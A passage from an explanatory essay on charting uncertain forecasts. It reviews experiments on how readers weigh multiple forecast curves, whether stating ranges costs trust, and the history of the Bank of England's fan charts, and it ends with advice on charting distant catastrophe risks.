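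*Striking a Balance* (2024), a later study, avoids this problem by using five sets of Covid-19 forecasts from different dates, each with 24 to 44 forecasts. It compares charts of every forecast with charts that condense them in several ways. For one condensed chart, a computer sorted the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended up after four weeks, and the chart showed one forecast from each group. A forecast far from all the others formed its own group, so it stayed on the chart.

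In the first experiment, 695 participants clicked on an image 767 pixels high to mark the number of deaths they expected. Their answers were about 15 pixels closer to the truth with eight representative forecasts than with all the forecasts, and they were 9 points out of 100 less surprised by the outcome. In a second experiment, with 389 people, accuracy improved by 10 pixels, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the effect on surprise was almost unchanged.

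The choice of test cases may have favored the chart with eight lines. The researchers classified the outcome as agreeing with the forecasts in only one of the five sets. Because the chart shows one line per group, a lone forecast gets as much space as a large group of similar ones. This helps when most forecasters are wrong, but when most are right it could lead readers to give the exceptions too much weight.

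Another design merged similar forecasts and drew paths darker where more forecasts agreed. Compared with people who saw every forecast, people who used this design were less likely to name a range that contained the outcome, and they were more surprised. Their comments suggested that they had focused on the darkest lines. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing rival models as thin lines and their average as a thick one, since readers may look only at the average.

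### Cumulative curves and the lone pessimist

The experiment closest to showing people a graph of rival catastrophe forecasts is in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025). Participants decided whether to send Peruvian farmers blankets for their alpacas before a cold night. Blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them before a freeze cost $5,000, so sending them was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Participants first decided from single cumulative curves, then from several at once.

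In the first experiment, 156 people saw either seven evenly spaced curves or a shaded box between the two outermost ones. The researchers worked out how much weight each person gave to the most optimistic and the most pessimistic forecast:

probability used = γ × (lowest chance of freezing) + (1 − γ) × (highest chance of freezing)

The average γ was 0.26 for the curves and 0.23 for the box. People therefore gave the pessimistic forecast about three-quarters of the weight, whichever display they saw.

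In the second experiment, 142 people saw charts on which all the curves but one lay close together. When the lone curve was optimistic, γ fell to 0.14, so people largely ignored it. When it was pessimistic, γ rose to 0.64. About two-fifths of that group had a γ above 0.8, roughly the value for someone who averaged the clustered curves and ignored the lone one.

This difference could change the decision in the doubling example. The chance of arrival by year 5 is 50%, 8% or 0.3%, depending on the curve, and the minister should act if the chance is above 10%. With a γ of 0.26, the minister would treat the chance as 37% and act, but with a γ of 0.85, the minister would treat it as 8% and wait. A forecaster could push the minister towards waiting, without any new evidence, by adding a dozen slow-growth curves that differ only slightly from one another.

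Readers combine forecasts in different ways, even when there are only a few. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others picked one and treated it as the answer. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. Cumulative curves from different forecasters often cross, which means only that both forecasters give the same probability of the event by that date.

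### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials sometimes leave out a range because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website.

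People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little, and mostly when they had read the vague wording. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that a numerical range makes people less confident in the number, as it should, without making them distrust whoever published it. Readers can see from a range how wrong the number could be, but with "somewhat higher or lower" they have to guess, and some may suspect that the source doesn't know either.

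The finding also held during the pandemic, when people had more reason to care about the figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 10,519 people in several countries about Covid-19 statistics. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. Further experiments gave similar results for future Covid-19 figures, which are closer to forecasts than last month's unemployment rate is.

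Leaving out the range can also reduce trust later. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may resent having been given an uncertain estimate as an absolute figure. Weather experiments in Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc's *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012) support her warning. Participants decided night after night whether to salt the roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions, trusted the forecast more, and were harmed less by forecast errors than those who saw only a temperature.

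But people can trust a range without understanding it. In a third experiment, in February 2022, Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same shaded interval with different captions. Average trust was 70 out of 100 when the caption called it a 95% interval and 67 for 99%. It was still 53 for 50% and 51 for 25%, even though a 25% interval should miss the outcome three times out of four. Readers would probably have trusted the Parkfield forecasters' narrow 95% interval as much as a sound one.

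These experiments used familiar statistics or near-term forecasts. None of the participants saw a range as wide as Kokotajlo's from March 2026, which covered more than two decades. Readers might conclude from a range that wide that the forecaster knows nothing, or they might see the forecaster as honest.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart, a set of shaded bands that widen into the future. In the version it later settled on, inflation should fall within the darkest band 30% of the time, within that band or the next paler pair 60% of the time, and within the whole fan 90% of the time.

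The Bank builds each fan from two halves of a bell curve with different widths, σ₁ below the most probable value and σ₂ above it. The chance that inflation ends up above the most probable value is then

σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

If the most probable value of inflation is 2%, σ₁ is 0.8 percentage points and σ₂ is 1.2, then the chance of inflation above 2% is 60% and average inflation is about 2.3%. A single line at 2% would not show that the Bank thought inflation was more likely than not to overshoot its target.

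Fan charts can also be checked against outcomes. In *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts, and the Bank of England's fan charts*, Kenneth Wallis (2003) compared the Bank's early charts with actual inflation. He found that the forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but that by a year ahead the fans had widened too much and overstated the risk of high inflation. A later forecast understated this risk. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022, far outside the fan.

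After that miss, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he advised it to drop the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, gave readers little information that the Bank couldn't give more directly, and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish a few alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast, showing what it would do if, for example, inflation proved more persistent than expected.

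There is a good case for this. The Bank will change interest rates if inflation departs from its forecast, and households and lenders want to know how. A fan chart drawn for one assumed path of interest rates can't show them. Its width is also based largely on past forecast errors, so a long quiet period can make it too narrow just before a shock.

A pension fund that needs the chance of inflation above 4% could get it from the fan chart, but not from two scenarios without probabilities. Wallis couldn't have graded such scenarios as he graded the fan charts. Readers may also mistake one of the scenarios for the forecast, as they did with RCP8.5. Bernanke's plan reduces that risk because the Bank still publishes a central forecast. The plan could also have kept a few of the probabilities in a table. The public's inattention is a reason to simplify a chart, but it doesn't show that the numbers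 behind the chart were useless to the people who read them.

The Bank accepted Bernanke's recommendations and introduced changes gradually. Its November 2024 report set out three cases for how persistent inflation might be and based the central forecast on the second. The May 2025 report had two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. In November 2025 the Bank also began to publish a short statement by each member of its rate-setting committee, so readers could see disagreements that a single collective forecast did not show.

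This case is of limited use to forecasters of catastrophe. The Bank issues a forecast every quarter and learns within two or three years how accurate it was, so a decade provides about 40 forecasts to grade, though many of them share the same shocks. Forecasters of catastrophe have no such record to show whether a fan is too narrow, so they would always have to rely on judgement to set its width.

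### Drawing a chart for a distant danger

The experiments comparing displays used forecasts of no more than a few weeks. The IPCC graph covers a century, but its readers only explained what they saw and made no decisions. Advice on charting dates decades away is therefore an extrapolation, and some of it is better supported than the rest.

The interviews about the IPCC graph are a reason to state on the chart itself why the lines differ. A legend has room for "each line assumes a different climate policy" or "each line comes from a different model of the same policy." The existing caption didn't prevent the mistakes, though no one has shown that such labels would have.

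A sensible maximum is six to nine curves per chart. In the experiment with closely spaced forecasts, at least 91% of people could count eight curves to within one, but fewer than half could do so with 14. If a forecaster selects eight curves from 40, the caption should give the number of forecasts each one represents, because readers might otherwise dismiss a curve that represents ten forecasts or trust one that represents a single outlier.

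Cumulative curves suit readers who need the probability by a given date, because they can read it off the vertical axis. They show a typical date less clearly. Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to nontechnical people*, tested nine displays and found that a cumulative curve alone could badly mislead people about the average. They suggested drawing it directly above a density curve, which shows how probable each value is, and marking the average on both. For a forecast of dates, the median is more useful to mark, because a long tail of late dates can move the average by decades.

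None of these experiments tested a table beside the chart. A table that only repeats the plotted values would probably do little, because the interviewees scored best at reading values. Printing the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, as in the caption for the doubling example, would probably help more. The people deciding about alpacas knew the costs, but on average they sent blankets only when the chance of freezing reached 31%, instead of 20%. A minister who erred in the same proportion would not buy protection until the chance of early arrival was about 15%, and would wrongly wait at 12%.
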